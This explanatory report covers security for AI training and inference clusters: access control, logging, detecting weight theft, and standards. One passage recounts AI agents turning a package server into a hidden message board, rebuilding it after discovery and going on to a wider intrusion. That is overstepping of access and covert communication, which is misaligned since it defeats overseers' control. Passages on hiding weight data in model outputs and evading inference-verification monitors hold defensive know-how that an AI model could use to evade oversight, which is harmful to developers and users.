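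Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. At level 2, teams informally share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. Level 3 adds formal membership lists for each compartment, document labels and monitoring of what passes between compartments. Level 4 separates compartments with encryption and removes most of the systems they share. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

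TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats* describes limits that OpenAI reportedly introduced in 2025 on who could work on or discuss sensitive projects. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, only approved staff could talk about it in shared parts of the office. Digital Watch's *OpenAI locks down operations after DeepSeek model concerns* calls the practice "information tenting" and adds that internet use required approval.

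Strict compartments would make the failed run much harder to diagnose. The cause could be in the training data, the optimizer or the network software, and a researcher cleared for only one of these might never find it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that the level 5 rule is especially hard for AI research because researchers often combine ideas from several areas.

An AI coding assistant that can search a company's whole codebase can also weaken compartments, because it may reveal one team's methods to someone on another team. The simplest precaution is to give the assistant only the permissions of the person using it, a familiar job for an engineer who has set up a company search tool.

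### Does tight access slow research too much?

The case against tight access goes roughly as follows:

1. Researchers can't foresee what access they will need.
2. Every unforeseen need therefore means a request and a wait.
3. Waiting is expensive, because research depends on many quick experiments and idle accelerators cost a lot.
4. The lost research is worth more than the thefts that tight access would prevent.

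The claim about foresight is half true. Anyone who has run a large job could have predicted that the failed run's owner would want a shell on some server, though not which server would look suspicious. A security team can approve kinds of access in advance and leave the details open. This helps less when a researcher wants another team's model or runs new code, because in those cases the details are what matter.

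Researchers with an unforeseen need also don't have to wait, because software can grant a routine request at once, record it and withdraw the access a few hours later. OpenAI designed AccessManager so that its policies could be strict for some resources and flexible for others. But someone with a stolen account gets access just as quickly. Automatic grants are therefore best for resources whose loss the developer could survive, or where its monitoring would catch misuse quickly.

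The amount of work lost to waiting depends mostly on how long each wait lasts. Suppose each of 200 researchers makes two requests a week, waits half an hour for each and can do other useful work for half of it. The group loses 100 hours a week out of 8,000, or about 1.3 percent. If each wait is four hours, the loss rises to 10 percent. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a team facing complaints should try to answer requests faster before it removes any controls.

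Waiting for access usually leaves few accelerators idle, because a team can restart the main job from a good checkpoint and investigate the fault on a few spare servers. A 20-minute wait wastes about 11 GPU-hours on four eight-GPU servers, compared with about 5,500 on a stopped job of 16,384 GPUs. If the fault returns after every restart, the whole job may have to wait for the diagnosis, so the people on call for a large run should have their access before the run starts.

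The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed mainly about whether preventing thefts justifies the lost research at a particular organisation. Both sides generally accepted that security is necessary and that strong security is costly. A company that fears ordinary criminals and one that fears a hostile state can reasonably reach different conclusions.

Weak security can also slow research, as OpenAI's two-week pause in August showed. If better controls reliably prevented one such pause a year, they would save time overall as long as they slowed the affected training by less than about 4 percent. Preventing harm to other companies would be a further benefit. But OpenAI has not published evidence that tighter access alone would have made the pause unnecessary.

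The argument is convincing against requiring human approval for every shell, package and checkpoint. It is much weaker against strict control of complete frontier weights and the routes by which they could leave, since most researchers need access to them only some of the time.

Very little of this debate rests on measurements. OpenAI gave the length of its pause and estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the model use it covers, but it didn't estimate the research time lost to access controls. RAND based its five levels on published research and the judgment of 20 experts, who rated which attacks were feasible and which defences would work. Its statement that the lowest levels impose little burden is therefore also a judgment. Results from Anthropic's isolation prototypes would be better evidence than either source.

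A new security engineer can collect their own numbers instead of waiting for another company's. The access system can record how long each request takes, how many requests approvers refuse and how many jobs fail because a grant expired. A few researchers can try the same debugging task in the current environment and a stricter one before the stricter one opens to everyone. A rise in stray checkpoints would be another warning sign, because researchers who find the official route too slow tend to make their own copies.

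## Logging and detection without slowing the job

A security team that gives researchers broad access has to rely more on records of how they use it. These records take few resources to collect in a cloud fleet, but in a GPU cluster, a server that pauses to write a log can delay a whole training job, and the interconnect traffic bypasses the software that would normally record it.

### Three kinds of record

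Companies often send all their logs to one system, but the logs serve different purposes. An audit log records who did what, such as which account read a file. Security telemetry helps a team find signs of an attack, such as an unfamiliar program starting on a server. Performance telemetry measures how the hardware and software behave.

| | Audit logs | Security telemetry | Performance telemetry |
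|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud sources that carry over | Identity logs, Kubernetes audit logs, storage access logs | Front-end flow logs, records of programs starting | Processor, memory and disk measurements |
| What a GPU cluster adds | Scheduler records, BMC logins, requests for checkpoint keys | Failed attestation, warnings from the interconnect's manager | GPU activity and errors, interconnect port counters |
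| If some records are missing | The team can't prove who acted | An attack may go unnoticed | A chart has a gap |

Identity logs carry over almost unchanged. Kubernetes audit logs record who created a pod or opened a shell in one, but not what the person typed there. On a Slurm cluster, the scheduler's job records have to serve that purpose. Storage access logs are reliable for object storage, but under NFS with AUTH_SYS, an intruder with root can make their access appear in the log under another user's ID.

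Flow logs, which record which machines connected and how much data they exchanged, work well on the front-end network. OpenAI uses Cilium, networking software that runs in the Linux kernel and identifies connections by workload instead of by address. Cisco, which bought the company behind Cilium in 2024, says engineers can use it to trace every flow in a cluster and that there is no realistic way around its rules. Those claims are fair for ordinary connections from a container, but not for RDMA.

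Performance telemetry is often another team's responsibility, but it can reveal an intrusion that security tools have missed. Nanos and colleagues give a timeline of the events that led to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents began using an internal package server as a message board on 12 May. OpenAI discovered this on 4 July, after the agents' heavy use caused the server to fail. The agents rebuilt the message board on 8 July, and OpenAI detected their wider intrusion on 19 July. An alert for unexpected writes to the package server might have exposed the problem weeks earlier, since a closed test environment normally only needs to download packages.

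### The gap on the interconnect

RDMA transfers don't appear in kernel-level tools or in the flow logs a server collects about itself. The CPU usually at least prepares each transfer, but in a newer arrangement the GPU writes the request itself and signals the network card directly. *SigmaTrace* (Baydamirli and Unat, 2026) explains that the host can't distinguish these signals from the GPU's many other memory operations. Profiling tools from NVIDIA and AMD can show a network card's total traffic, but not which process or GPU sent it.

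Baydamirli and Unat built a tool that closes part of this gap. It redirects the GPU's signal to ordinary memory, records the request and passes it on to the network card. For transfers that the CPU starts, tracing slowed AllReduce by 1.3 percent on 128 GPUs, and by under 2 percent in a test with AMD's communication software on 1,024 GPUs. The slowdown for a whole training step would be smaller, because AllReduce is only part of the step. But the tool was designed to find performance problems, and it loads inside the program it watches, so a malicious program could probably avoid it.

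The provider's RDMA network may also lack the usual tools for monitoring traffic. According to Google Cloud's *RDMA network profiles*, these networks don't support Packet Mirroring, which copies traffic to an inspection system, or Connectivity Tests, which check whether one machine can reach another. They allow all traffic by default. Virtual machines on RoCE support a limited set of firewall rules, but bare-metal servers don't support any.

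According to the same page, the RDMA cards can't have external addresses or access the internet. An intruder could move a model between servers over the interconnect without leaving a flow record, but would still need the front-end network, or some other exit, to get it out of the cluster. Security teams should therefore watch servers with both a fast interconnect and a route to the outside most closely.

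On the interconnect itself, they can combine three sources:

- **Fabric-manager events.** The software that manages the interconnect can report a new device, a duplicate identifier, a changed cable or a request with the wrong key. It also needs prompt patching. Do Son (2026), in *NVIDIA Releases Security Fixes for UFM Enterprise and DGX Spark*, reports fixes for NVIDIA's own fabric manager.
- **Port counters.** Switches count the data that passes through each port, along with errors and rejected packets. An intruder with root on a server can't alter the switch's count.
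- **Scheduler records.** These show which servers should be working together at a given time. Heavy traffic from a server with no job is suspicious even if nobody knows what the traffic contains.

Port counters show how much data moved but not what it was or, usually, where it went. Each server in Lablup's cluster has 3.2 terabits per second of bandwidth, enough to send out a 2 TB model in five seconds. If the team reads the counters every 30 seconds, up to 12 TB could move between readings. An extra 2 TB would be obvious on an idle server but might look like normal variation in a busy training job. On RoCE, the provider may be able to sample packet headers at the switch, which would show the destination.

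### How a short pause becomes a large delay

Suppose a security agent pauses each of 2,048 servers for 50 milliseconds on one training step in a thousand, and the pauses are independent. The step is on time only if none of the servers pauses:

share of steps delayed = 1 − 0.999^2,048 ≈ 87 percent

average delay = 0.87 × 50 ms ≈ 44 ms per step

The agent would delay an independent server by an average of 0.05 milliseconds per step, but it delays the synchronous job about 870 times as much. If a step normally takes five seconds, the job runs 0.9 percent slower. Over 54 days, the delay adds up to about 11 hours, or 185,000 GPU-hours with eight GPUs per server.

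On eight servers, the same agent would delay fewer than 1 percent of steps, and the average delay would be 0.4 milliseconds. The calculation also assumes that every pause delays the step, but the CPU may already have queued 50 milliseconds of work for the GPU. Engineers should therefore measure the effect with the agent on and off, using as many servers as they can.

One remedy is to run every agent during the same step, so that all the servers pause together. Only one step in a thousand is then delayed, and the time lost over 54 days falls from 11 hours to about 47 seconds. The agents could start at a set clock time or when the job saves a checkpoint. This works for periodic tasks such as checking files, but not for an agent that has to respond to each event as it happens.

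GPU servers often have processor cores to spare, so operators can also reserve a few for the agent and keep the training processes off them. But a check inside the kernel usually runs on the core that triggered it, so reserving cores doesn't remove the delay it causes. Operators can reduce that delay by limiting such checks to rare events, such as a program starting, instead of checking every file read.

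A third option is to collect front-end network records on the DPU, where collection uses none of the server's processor time. An intruder with root on the server can't turn it off if the DPU is in zero-trust mode. However, the DPU can't identify which program opened a connection, and it might not carry the interconnect traffic. In a rented cluster, the tenant also has to ask the provider for the records.

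The team can run full disk scans when a server is between jobs. They can also scan a training job's container image once before the job starts, instead of scanning 2,048 copies during the run.

### When monitoring becomes an exposure

Monitoring systems collect information from the whole cluster, so a mistake in one can expose every tenant's data. One provider that Nanos and colleagues audited gave them a Grafana dashboard that charted data from Prometheus, the program that collects and stores it. At first, the dashboard also showed another tenant's machine. The provider fixed the display, but the auditors then found that the dashboard's access token could still read every tenant's data in Prometheus.

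The exposed data included:

- GPU activity and NVLink traffic
- how much storage each directory used
- Slurm project names and Kubernetes pod names
- the number of requests to customers' models, and how quickly the models began to answer
- measurements from firewalls and switches
- the names of customers who rented GPUs through a reseller

A rival could use this data to learn which projects a company was running and how busy its service was, and an intruder could use it to choose a target, even though it contains no model weights. The provider had separated tenants only in the user interface. A safer design gives each tenant its own token and has the data server reject requests for anyone else's records.

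Monitoring software can also be attacked. NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter reads temperature, memory use, errors and other measurements from a server's GPUs and publishes them at a web address for software such as Prometheus to collect. NVIDIA disclosed a flaw in the tool, CVE-2026-47483, on 28 July 2026, and the press covered the security firm Lava's account in October. Markovic (2026), in *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*, reports that an attacker who could reach the tool could exhaust its memory without logging in. If it crashed, the operator would no longer see the state of the GPUs. The load from an attack could also slow training or inference on the same server.

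Lava found about 2,100 servers, with more than 12,000 GPUs between them, that exposed the tool to the internet without a password. About a quarter also exposed the debugging feature that contains the flaw. Lava first assumed that the operators had misconfigured it, but then found the same behaviour in NVIDIA's official, unmodified container.

Many of these machines were not part of AI clusters. *Lava flags NVIDIA DCGM flaw exposing AI GPU servers* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that consumer GPUs and mining farms accounted for 35 percent of the GPUs, and neoclouds for 25 percent. The cloud providers involved said that customers had installed most of the exposed services. A new bare-metal tenant could easily make this mistake by installing a standard monitoring tool and assuming that the provider's firewall protects it.

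Operators should update the tool and allow only their own monitoring servers to connect to it. Lagonsin gives the fixed version as 4.8.2, but AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) lists versions "through 4.8.2" as affected, so it is safest to check NVIDIA's bulletin. Published settings from Chainguard, a container image supplier, now leave the debugging feature off by default and require a login or TLS when it is on.

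### What GPU measurements reveal

Security software usually runs on the CPU and watches the programs there. In slides for a March 2026 talk at the SoCal Linux Expo, an engineer building an intrusion detection system for GPUs warns that malware can therefore hide some of its work on the GPU, and calls for tamper-evident records of every GPU operation. Such records would be ideal for an investigator, but detailed recording can greatly slow a job. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites an earlier system whose profiling tool added 1,200 to 5,300 percent to a program's running time.

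Rahman and Tajdari tested a method with much less overhead. They read nine standard measurements once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speeds, and this had no measurable effect on the work. Their data came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, with up to eight GPUs in a server. A classifier told training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. When they used knowledge of how an earlier version worked to disguise training in ways that were new to the classifier, it detected only 43 to 87 percent of cases.

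The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the samples that contained no training. At that rate, an operator that checked 1,000 inference GPUs once an hour would get about 30 false alarms an hour. Requiring several suspicious samples in a row or using a stricter threshold would reduce that number. Default settings can also make detection harder, since NVIDIA's *Collecting GPU Telemetry* gives the DCGM Exporter's normal interval as 30 seconds, much longer than the interval in the experiment.

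Smaller signals are harder to interpret. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) describes tests on a single L40S GPU with no other users. A stand-in for cryptocurrency mining raised the temperature by only 5.4°C, so a temperature alarm alone would probably miss it. Repeated copying between GPU and main memory showed up as low power combined with higher traffic on the link to the CPU. Normal work might hide that pattern on a GPU that was also serving user requests.

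An intruder with enough control of a server can also falsify the measurements. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no built-in sealed log. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided relying on the server's software by clamping a probe around a GPU's power cables. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, but tested only one H200. Attaching the probe also requires physical access, which a tenant rarely has.

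Ordinary power meters are a cheaper way to check the server's own reports. *Bit2Watt* (2026) notes that routine facility monitoring mostly records coarse averages and was designed for operations, not for catching attackers. Those averages could still expose a server that reports idle GPUs while drawing full power for an hour.

The most useful alarm may be a simple one that needs no classifier and goes off when a GPU is busy but the scheduler has assigned it no job. This probably means that somebody is using the GPU without permission or that the scheduler's records are wrong. Elastic's *Nvidia GPU Monitoring* explains that the DCGM Exporter can label its measurements with the Kubernetes pod and namespace, which lets a team match them with the audit log. But GPU measurements can't show whose model is training or whether the person who started the job had permission.

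### A researcher and a thief copy the same checkpoint

A researcher might copy a checkpoint to begin a new experiment, and a week later a thief using the researcher's stolen account might copy the same file. The storage log would show the same account, file and number of bytes for both copies, and access rules would allow both because the account's permissions are valid. The team needs context from other records to tell the theft from the legitimate copy.

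| Record | Researcher | Thief |
|---|---|---|
| Identity log | Usual device and location | New device, or a server where the researcher has no job |
| Scheduler | A new job uses the copy | No matching job |
| Destination | The experiment's folder, inside the secure boundary | A server with a route out, or an unfamiliar storage account |
| What was copied | Often the full checkpoint, to resume training | Perhaps only the weights |
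| Next few hours | GPUs load the copy and start training | The copy sits unused, or someone compresses or splits it |

Most of these clues are weak on their own. An honest researcher may be travelling, may need only the weights for fine-tuning, or may copy a file on Friday for a job that starts on Monday. A thief can submit a real job as cover, and a dishonest researcher already has the right device and location. The destination is the hardest clue to disguise because a thief eventually has to move the model out, which gives egress alarms another chance to detect the theft.

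Even a good rule will mostly flag honest people. If 200 researchers each copy two checkpoints a week, they make 20,800 copies a year. If one of those is a theft, a rule that wrongly flags 1 percent of honest copies will produce about 208 false alarms for every real one. The first response therefore has to take little of anyone's time. The system can automatically message the researcher's phone to check whether they made the copy, while letting work inside the boundary continue and blocking the file from leaving. This would catch many stolen accounts, but not a researcher who is the thief.

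The team can also collect the missing context when the copy is made. A standard copying tool could require the experiment's name and record whether a person or an AI agent made the request. This takes a researcher a few seconds, and the security team can then focus on copies that bypassed the tool or that no job used within a few days.

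## Inference clusters that must face the internet

Only employees and their programs should be able to reach a training cluster. An inference cluster, which runs finished models to answer requests, also has to serve outside users. It holds the same weights for months, and an operator may run copies of them at many sites, including sites owned by other companies.

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a paper on hiding weights in GPU memory, explains how serving a finished model helps a thief. The weights stay the same while the model answers millions of requests, so a thief who can read only part of the memory at a time can come back for more and combine the pieces. During training, the weights change at every step, and the work runs on a few clusters that the developer manages closely.

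### Familiar tools and larger problems

Much of a cloud engineer's experience fits inference better than training. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes an AI gateway that receives outside requests, sends each to a suitable server, limits how much a customer can use, and filters content. It resembles an ordinary API gateway and lets the operator keep the GPU servers off the internet.

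One request may contain ten tokens and another 100,000, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers can overload a service with inputs designed to need a lot of computation. The gateway should therefore limit tokens as well as requests.

Autoscaling, which adds servers when traffic rises, also works, but each new copy of the model has to fetch the weights first. That can take minutes for a large model, so operators need to start new copies early or keep spares running. The key service also has to release the decryption key at any hour without human approval. An intruder who passed off a machine as a new inference server would receive the whole model, so the service should require attestation and alert someone if the number of copies exceeds a set maximum.

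Rolling patches carry over from cloud practice with little change. Regional isolation gives each region its own accounts, keys and control plane, so an intruder in one region can't administer the rest. This protects users well, since a break-in exposes only that region's prompts, but it protects the weights much less because every region holds the complete model.

With twenty copies of a model at each of five sites, an attacker has 100 places to look for it, not counting the files on local disks. The hardware also varies more. According to elsiejang1's newsletter article *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Anthropic trains and runs its models on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's own chips. Each kind of chip has its own drivers and firmware, so securing one does little to secure the others. An attacker can also choose the site whose operator applies the developer's security rules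 least well.

### The path of one request

A request typically goes through these stages:

1. The gateway ends the encrypted connection, checks the customer's credentials and limits, logs the request, and chooses a copy of the model.
2. The scheduler in the serving software puts the request in a queue. It works in steps, each time choosing a batch of requests, running the model once and releasing the results. The popular serving program vLLM processes up to 2,048 tokens per step by default on an L40S GPU.
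3. The GPU reads the prompt and stores intermediate results for each token in the KV cache, so it doesn't have to process the whole prompt again for every new token.
4. The model produces the answer one token at a time, and the gateway sends it to the user.
5. The serving software keeps the cached results for a while in case another request begins with the same text. Providers describe keeping them for between five minutes and 24 hours.

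One user's data could mix with another's at several of these points. The gateway's logs may hold every user's prompts. On the GPU, one program handles a batch of requests from different customers, and only that program keeps their data apart. A container or virtual machine around the program can't separate the customers' data, because all of their requests run inside the same one.

A subtler problem is that the cache can leak one customer's prompts to another. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that serving software labels each block of cached results by its text alone, not by who sent it. If two customers send the same opening text, the second gets an answer sooner. A customer who guesses a text can therefore learn whether someone else sent it recently, and researchers have used this timing difference to recover prompts.

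Commercial services usually limit each cache to one organisation, workspace or account. In vLLM, an operator can do this with a salt, an extra value added to the label so that different customers' blocks never match. But *CachePrune* (2026) reports that isolating users this way removes most of the efficiency gained from caching.

Some researchers have proposed sharing the cache and delaying the faster answers to hide the timing difference. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) shows why this fails. When the GPU skips work for one request, every request waiting behind it also finishes sooner, so an attacker can learn about the cache from the timing of other requests. In tests on one server at up to half its capacity, a single attempt almost always revealed whether a text of 256 tokens or more was in the cache. Random delays had to be at least about ten times as long as the time saved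 to hide most of the signal.

Sun and Xiao also prove that if one customer's text noticeably speeds up another's requests, the speedup reveals something about that text. An operator with confidential customers should therefore use salts and accept the extra computation. Salting by account may still be too broad, because a reseller or an app can serve thousands of users through one account. Sun and Xiao recommend that whoever can tell the groups of users apart, in this case the reseller, pass a separate salt value for each group.

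### An inference provider on a shared cluster

When Nanos and colleagues audited the badly configured vCluster platform, one of the neighbouring tenants was a prominent company that sold inference on open models. It sold both directly and through OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many model providers. The company's users probably didn't know which GPU cloud it rented from, or that other tenants shared the servers.

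Nanos and colleagues write that any tenant on the platform could use a "trivial exploit" to get the personal information of people who used this company's service. Encrypting the connection would not have prevented this, because the provider has to decrypt a prompt before a model can process it. Prompts from coding assistants can be especially sensitive, since the assistant may include source code or a password it found in a file.

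An intruder might also have been able to change the model's answers. Some users let coding agents run commands without asking for approval, so if an altered answer contained a harmful command, the agent would run it on the developer's computer before anyone had a chance to notice it. A mistake at a GPU cloud could therefore let an attacker into companies that had never done business with that cloud.

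The auditors don't show that anyone did this, and they describe controlling the answers only as a possibility. But they do list reading data from public inference services among their results across all the providers.

A growing number of GPU clouds also sell inference on the hardware they rent out by the hour. Before sending confidential prompts to an inference company, a customer can ask who operates its servers and whether other tenants share them. Running coding agents in a sandbox and requiring approval for risky commands is also sensible, because it helps no matter which company in the chain makes a mistake.

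### An exit that has to stay open

An inference server has to send answers out, and an intruder who controls it can hide data in them. Suppose a service produces a million tokens a second, at four bytes each:

2 TB ÷ (1,000,000 × 4 bytes per second) = 500,000 seconds, or about 5.8 days

Customers would complain at once if pieces of a model replaced all their answers. But the service needs a limit of at least 4 megabytes per second, so limiting total traffic is not enough by itself. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* gives the contrasting example of a 5-kilobit-per-second limit, at which a 70-billion-parameter model would take over three years to send out. But that limit allows only about 150 tokens per second for all users together.

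The thief also has to receive the answers, perhaps through fake accounts. A thief who receives 1 percent of the traffic would need 579 days to steal 2 TB, or 36 days if the weights were first compressed 16-fold. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance of discovery each day. If that chance is 1 percent, the thief has a 94 percent chance of finishing a 5.8-day theft, about 70 percent for 36 days and 0.3 percent for 579 days. Limits on each account and checks for groups of fake accounts therefore add protection that a site-wide limit can't.

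The operator can also check answers for hidden data. A model chooses each token partly at random, using randomness generated from a starting number called a seed. If the operator runs the same prompt again with the same seed, it should get nearly the same answer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes logging every prompt, answer and seed, then repeating a random sample on an isolated server. An intruder who changes tokens to carry hidden data will cause mismatches. Checking a finished answer takes less GPU time than writing one, because the model can process all its tokens in parallel.

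For one 30-billion-parameter model, these checks would slow a thief by an estimated factor of at least 200. Stealing a 1 TB model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one, and the model might be out of date by then. The estimate assumes that the log and the checking server are secure and that the intruder can't predict which answers the operator will check. The checking server also needs its own copy of the weights, which the operator must protect too.

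Honest answers sometimes differ too, because GPUs may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested four models and found at least one mismatch in 41 to 87 percent of honest answers. Its monitor therefore gives more weight to mismatches that rounding is unlikely to explain, adds up the evidence over many answers, and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 percent.

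The monitor caught an intruder who didn't know the seeds after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model, and raised no false alarms in the tests. It did less well against an intruder who knew the seeds and changed only tokens that rounding might have changed anyway. On one model, it detected none of these attacks within 250 answers, even when each token carried 0.03 bits of hidden data, so operators should keep seeds secret where the design allows it. They may also have to recalibrate the monitor after a software update, because its guarantee holds only for the same model, serving software and kind of prompts.

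At 0.03 bits per token, even an intruder who received every answer from the million-token service would need about a year to copy out a 2 TB model compressed 16-fold. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit in about 8,500 tokens, or a few long answers. Monitoring the output can make stealing a large model impractical, but it can't protect passwords and keys, so an inference server should hold as few of them as possible.

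### RAND's data centre and CloakLM

Two designs from 2026 are meant to stop a thief from getting usable weights. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a special kind of building. CloakLM adds about 300 lines of code to existing serving software.

| | RAND's data centre | CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker it assumes | The most advanced state-backed groups | Someone outside the serving software who can read raw GPU memory or the link between CPU and GPU |
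| Cost | A purpose-built site with limited connections, fixed software and restricted entry | No measurable delay in normal steps; slower loading; about 1.5 seconds per GPU for each reshuffle |
| Uses it rules out | Most public services, agents that browse the web, models that change often | Servers whose operating system or hypervisor the developer can't trust; training; accelerators without NVIDIA's memory tools |

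RAND divides the site's systems into separate parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. On an ordinary connection, an intruder can both send commands in and take data out. With diodes, prompts could enter through one link and answers could leave through another, so neither link could carry traffic both ways. The answers could contain hidden data, so the site would still need to check its output.

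The parts exchange data through formally verified protocols, meaning engineers have proved mathematically that the protocols have certain properties. Such proofs are hard for large, complicated programs, so RAND keeps features to a minimum and designs the system for one purpose, down to the circuits. An operator would have to give up many of the conveniences of a cloud, such as quick software changes and remote repairs.

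RAND recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It says operators could build them now with proven technology, but the cost of running one is hard to judge because RAND's summary gives no price and the next steps it recommends are detailed design and prototypes.

In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a talk about defending an AI data centre against a hostile state, Comer and Young (2026) made similar choices. They accepted delays and intermittent service, kept the software fixed, removed networking and kept few staff on site. They also concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose design has "limited upside". An emergency service could hardly rely on a system that works intermittently, so the uses RAND recommends may need a less restrictive design.

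CloakLM is meant for much more ordinary services. Serving software normally stores a model's weights in order in large unbroken stretches of GPU memory, so someone who copies the raw memory can work out where each layer begins. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters them over separate 2-megabyte pages. It can reshuffle the pages later, and it fills spare capacity on the link between CPU and GPU with harmless traffic to slow copying. The serving software keeps track of where the pages are, so the model gives the same answers.

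Jain and colleagues tested this on L40S GPUs with models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. Without CloakLM, they rebuilt 11 GB of a model from copied memory in about eight hours, but with it they couldn't rebuild even 64 MB in that time. The extra traffic also meant that copying 48 GB took more than eight minutes instead of 45 seconds.

The same traffic slows loading by about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte. At that rate, a model with 1 TB of weights would take 18 minutes longer to load, which would make autoscaling much less useful. The tests used at most two GPUs, and a larger server might reduce the delay by loading many GPUs at once. An operator can also turn off the extra traffic and keep the shuffling.

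Jain and colleagues describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". The weights are still unencrypted. The tests used versions of existing attacks that expect memory to be in order, so an attacker who designed a method for shuffled pages might do better. CloakLM also relies on the host's operating system, hypervisor and firmware being trustworthy, so it wouldn't stop an intruder who breaks out of a container and gains root on the host, or a GPU cloud's own administrators if they control the hypervisor.

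Confidential computing is a better defence against those administrators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a form of it for inference that protects both the user's data and the model. But it controls access to GPU memory without encrypting the data stored there, so Jain and colleagues suggest using CloakLM as well. That combination could suit a developer serving the public from rented servers. RAND's design makes more sense for a model whose theft would be a national security problem and whose users can work within the site's limits.

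## What standards and employers ask of cloud security engineers

An engineer deciding what to learn before moving to GPU clusters can consult security standards, which describe the controls a cluster should have, and job advertisements, which describe the people employers want to build those controls. Most of the standards are new and several are still drafts, so they are a better guide to where the field is heading than to what clusters have today.

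### A familiar catalogue

Many cloud security engineers have already worked with SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. FedRAMP, the programme through which US agencies approve cloud services, draws on it. Each control has a code, such as AC-4 for the flow of information between systems. An organisation normally starts from a baseline, a ready-made selection of controls, and can then apply an overlay, which adjusts those controls for an unusual kind of system.

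NIST's *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (2026), released on 4 May, adjusts 60 controls for supercomputing, the tradition that shaped today's GPU clusters. It builds on *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), which divides a supercomputer into four zones. Users log in through the access zone, administrators run the system from the management zone, and the other two zones hold the computing servers and the storage.

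The overlay starts from NIST's moderate baseline. The public draft, by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, lists 287 controls from that baseline, so nearly four-fifths of them need no adjustment. Many of the adjustments in the draft deal with ordinary security habits that would interrupt or slow a long job:

- Companies usually log out idle users. An HPC user may look idle while waiting for other servers to finish, and a forced logout could leave the job hanging, so people with running jobs should stay logged in.
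- Users need a second authentication factor to enter the system, but they may then move between servers under the same identity without repeating it.
- Thousands of parallel processes can record the same event. Operators should remove the duplicates and keep the most detailed logs in the management zone.
- A firewall that inspects every packet can slow a large transfer, so it may inspect a copy of the traffic while the original continues.

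The draft also lets users log in only to the computing servers the scheduler has assigned to them, and never to the storage servers.

Some of this advice suits AI developers poorly. The draft gives the computing zone one of the lowest logging priorities, but in a GPU cluster that zone holds the model weights. It also says that intermediate results often have "little innate value", which may be true of a weather simulation but not of a training checkpoint. Guo and colleagues add that a system with several tenants may need its own overlay, so a GPU cloud provider can't treat this one as complete.

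NIST has begun work on those gaps. The July 2026 draft by Guo and Tomlinson applies the four zones to AI data centres and lists what is different about them. For example, it treats AI agents as possible insiders, because they act on their own with access they already have. It recommends that a person approve a model before it goes into production. It also warns that attackers could intercept traffic on the long-distance links used for training across several sites.

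Public comment on the draft closed on 25 September. The draft offers only basic recommendations and covers only the computing environment, leaving the building, power, cooling, supply chain and staff to a separate project. Guo and Tomlinson write that AI data centre security still lacks established standards and best practices. A new engineer could use the draft as a list of topics to ask about, but not as a guide to configuring a cluster.

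### RAND's levels and the SL5 standard

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* started with attackers instead of a catalogue of controls. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the researchers identified 38 attack methods, estimated how feasible each one was, and defined five security levels. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* describes the levels as thresholds with benchmarks for reaching them.

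In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart, who helps lead the task force, said that a system at level 1 can keep out only amateurs. She described level 3 as protection against criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 as protection for a developer that has become a priority target of a state. She informally estimated that most leading AI developers were then finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, but that estimate is now a year and a half old.

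The levels are useful in a job interview because the work differs so much between them. A cloud engineer could do much of the level 3 work with familiar tools, but at level 5 would also have to deal with chip design, shielded rooms and background checks.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* defines the highest security level as a list of controls. Version 0.1, published in March 2026, is an overlay of 43 controls from SP 800-53. It covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings and custom hardware. Later versions will build on existing US government baselines for sensitive systems. The standard assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and several years to spend on one operation.

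Because both overlays use the same codes, an engineer can compare their advice directly:

| Control | HPC overlay (2025 draft) | SL5 standard (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3, access | Access to one zone need not give access to another | Two people must approve sensitive operations on weights |
| AC-4, information flow | Outside users connect through the access zone | Outside data waits in a separate area until it passes screening |
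| CM-7, permitted software | Users often run their own programs, so isolate the users | Only tested and signed code may run near the weights |
| SC-8, data in transit | Encryption inside the system may be impractical; use a private network | Hardware encrypts all traffic between accelerators |

The two differ most on software. An HPC centre exists so that researchers can run programs they wrote, whereas the SL5 standard bans interactive coding in the enclaves that hold protected weights. A researcher working in one of these enclaves couldn't open a shell on a server to find out why a training run had failed. Less restricted experiments would run elsewhere on the same closed network, in confined environments without direct access to the weights.

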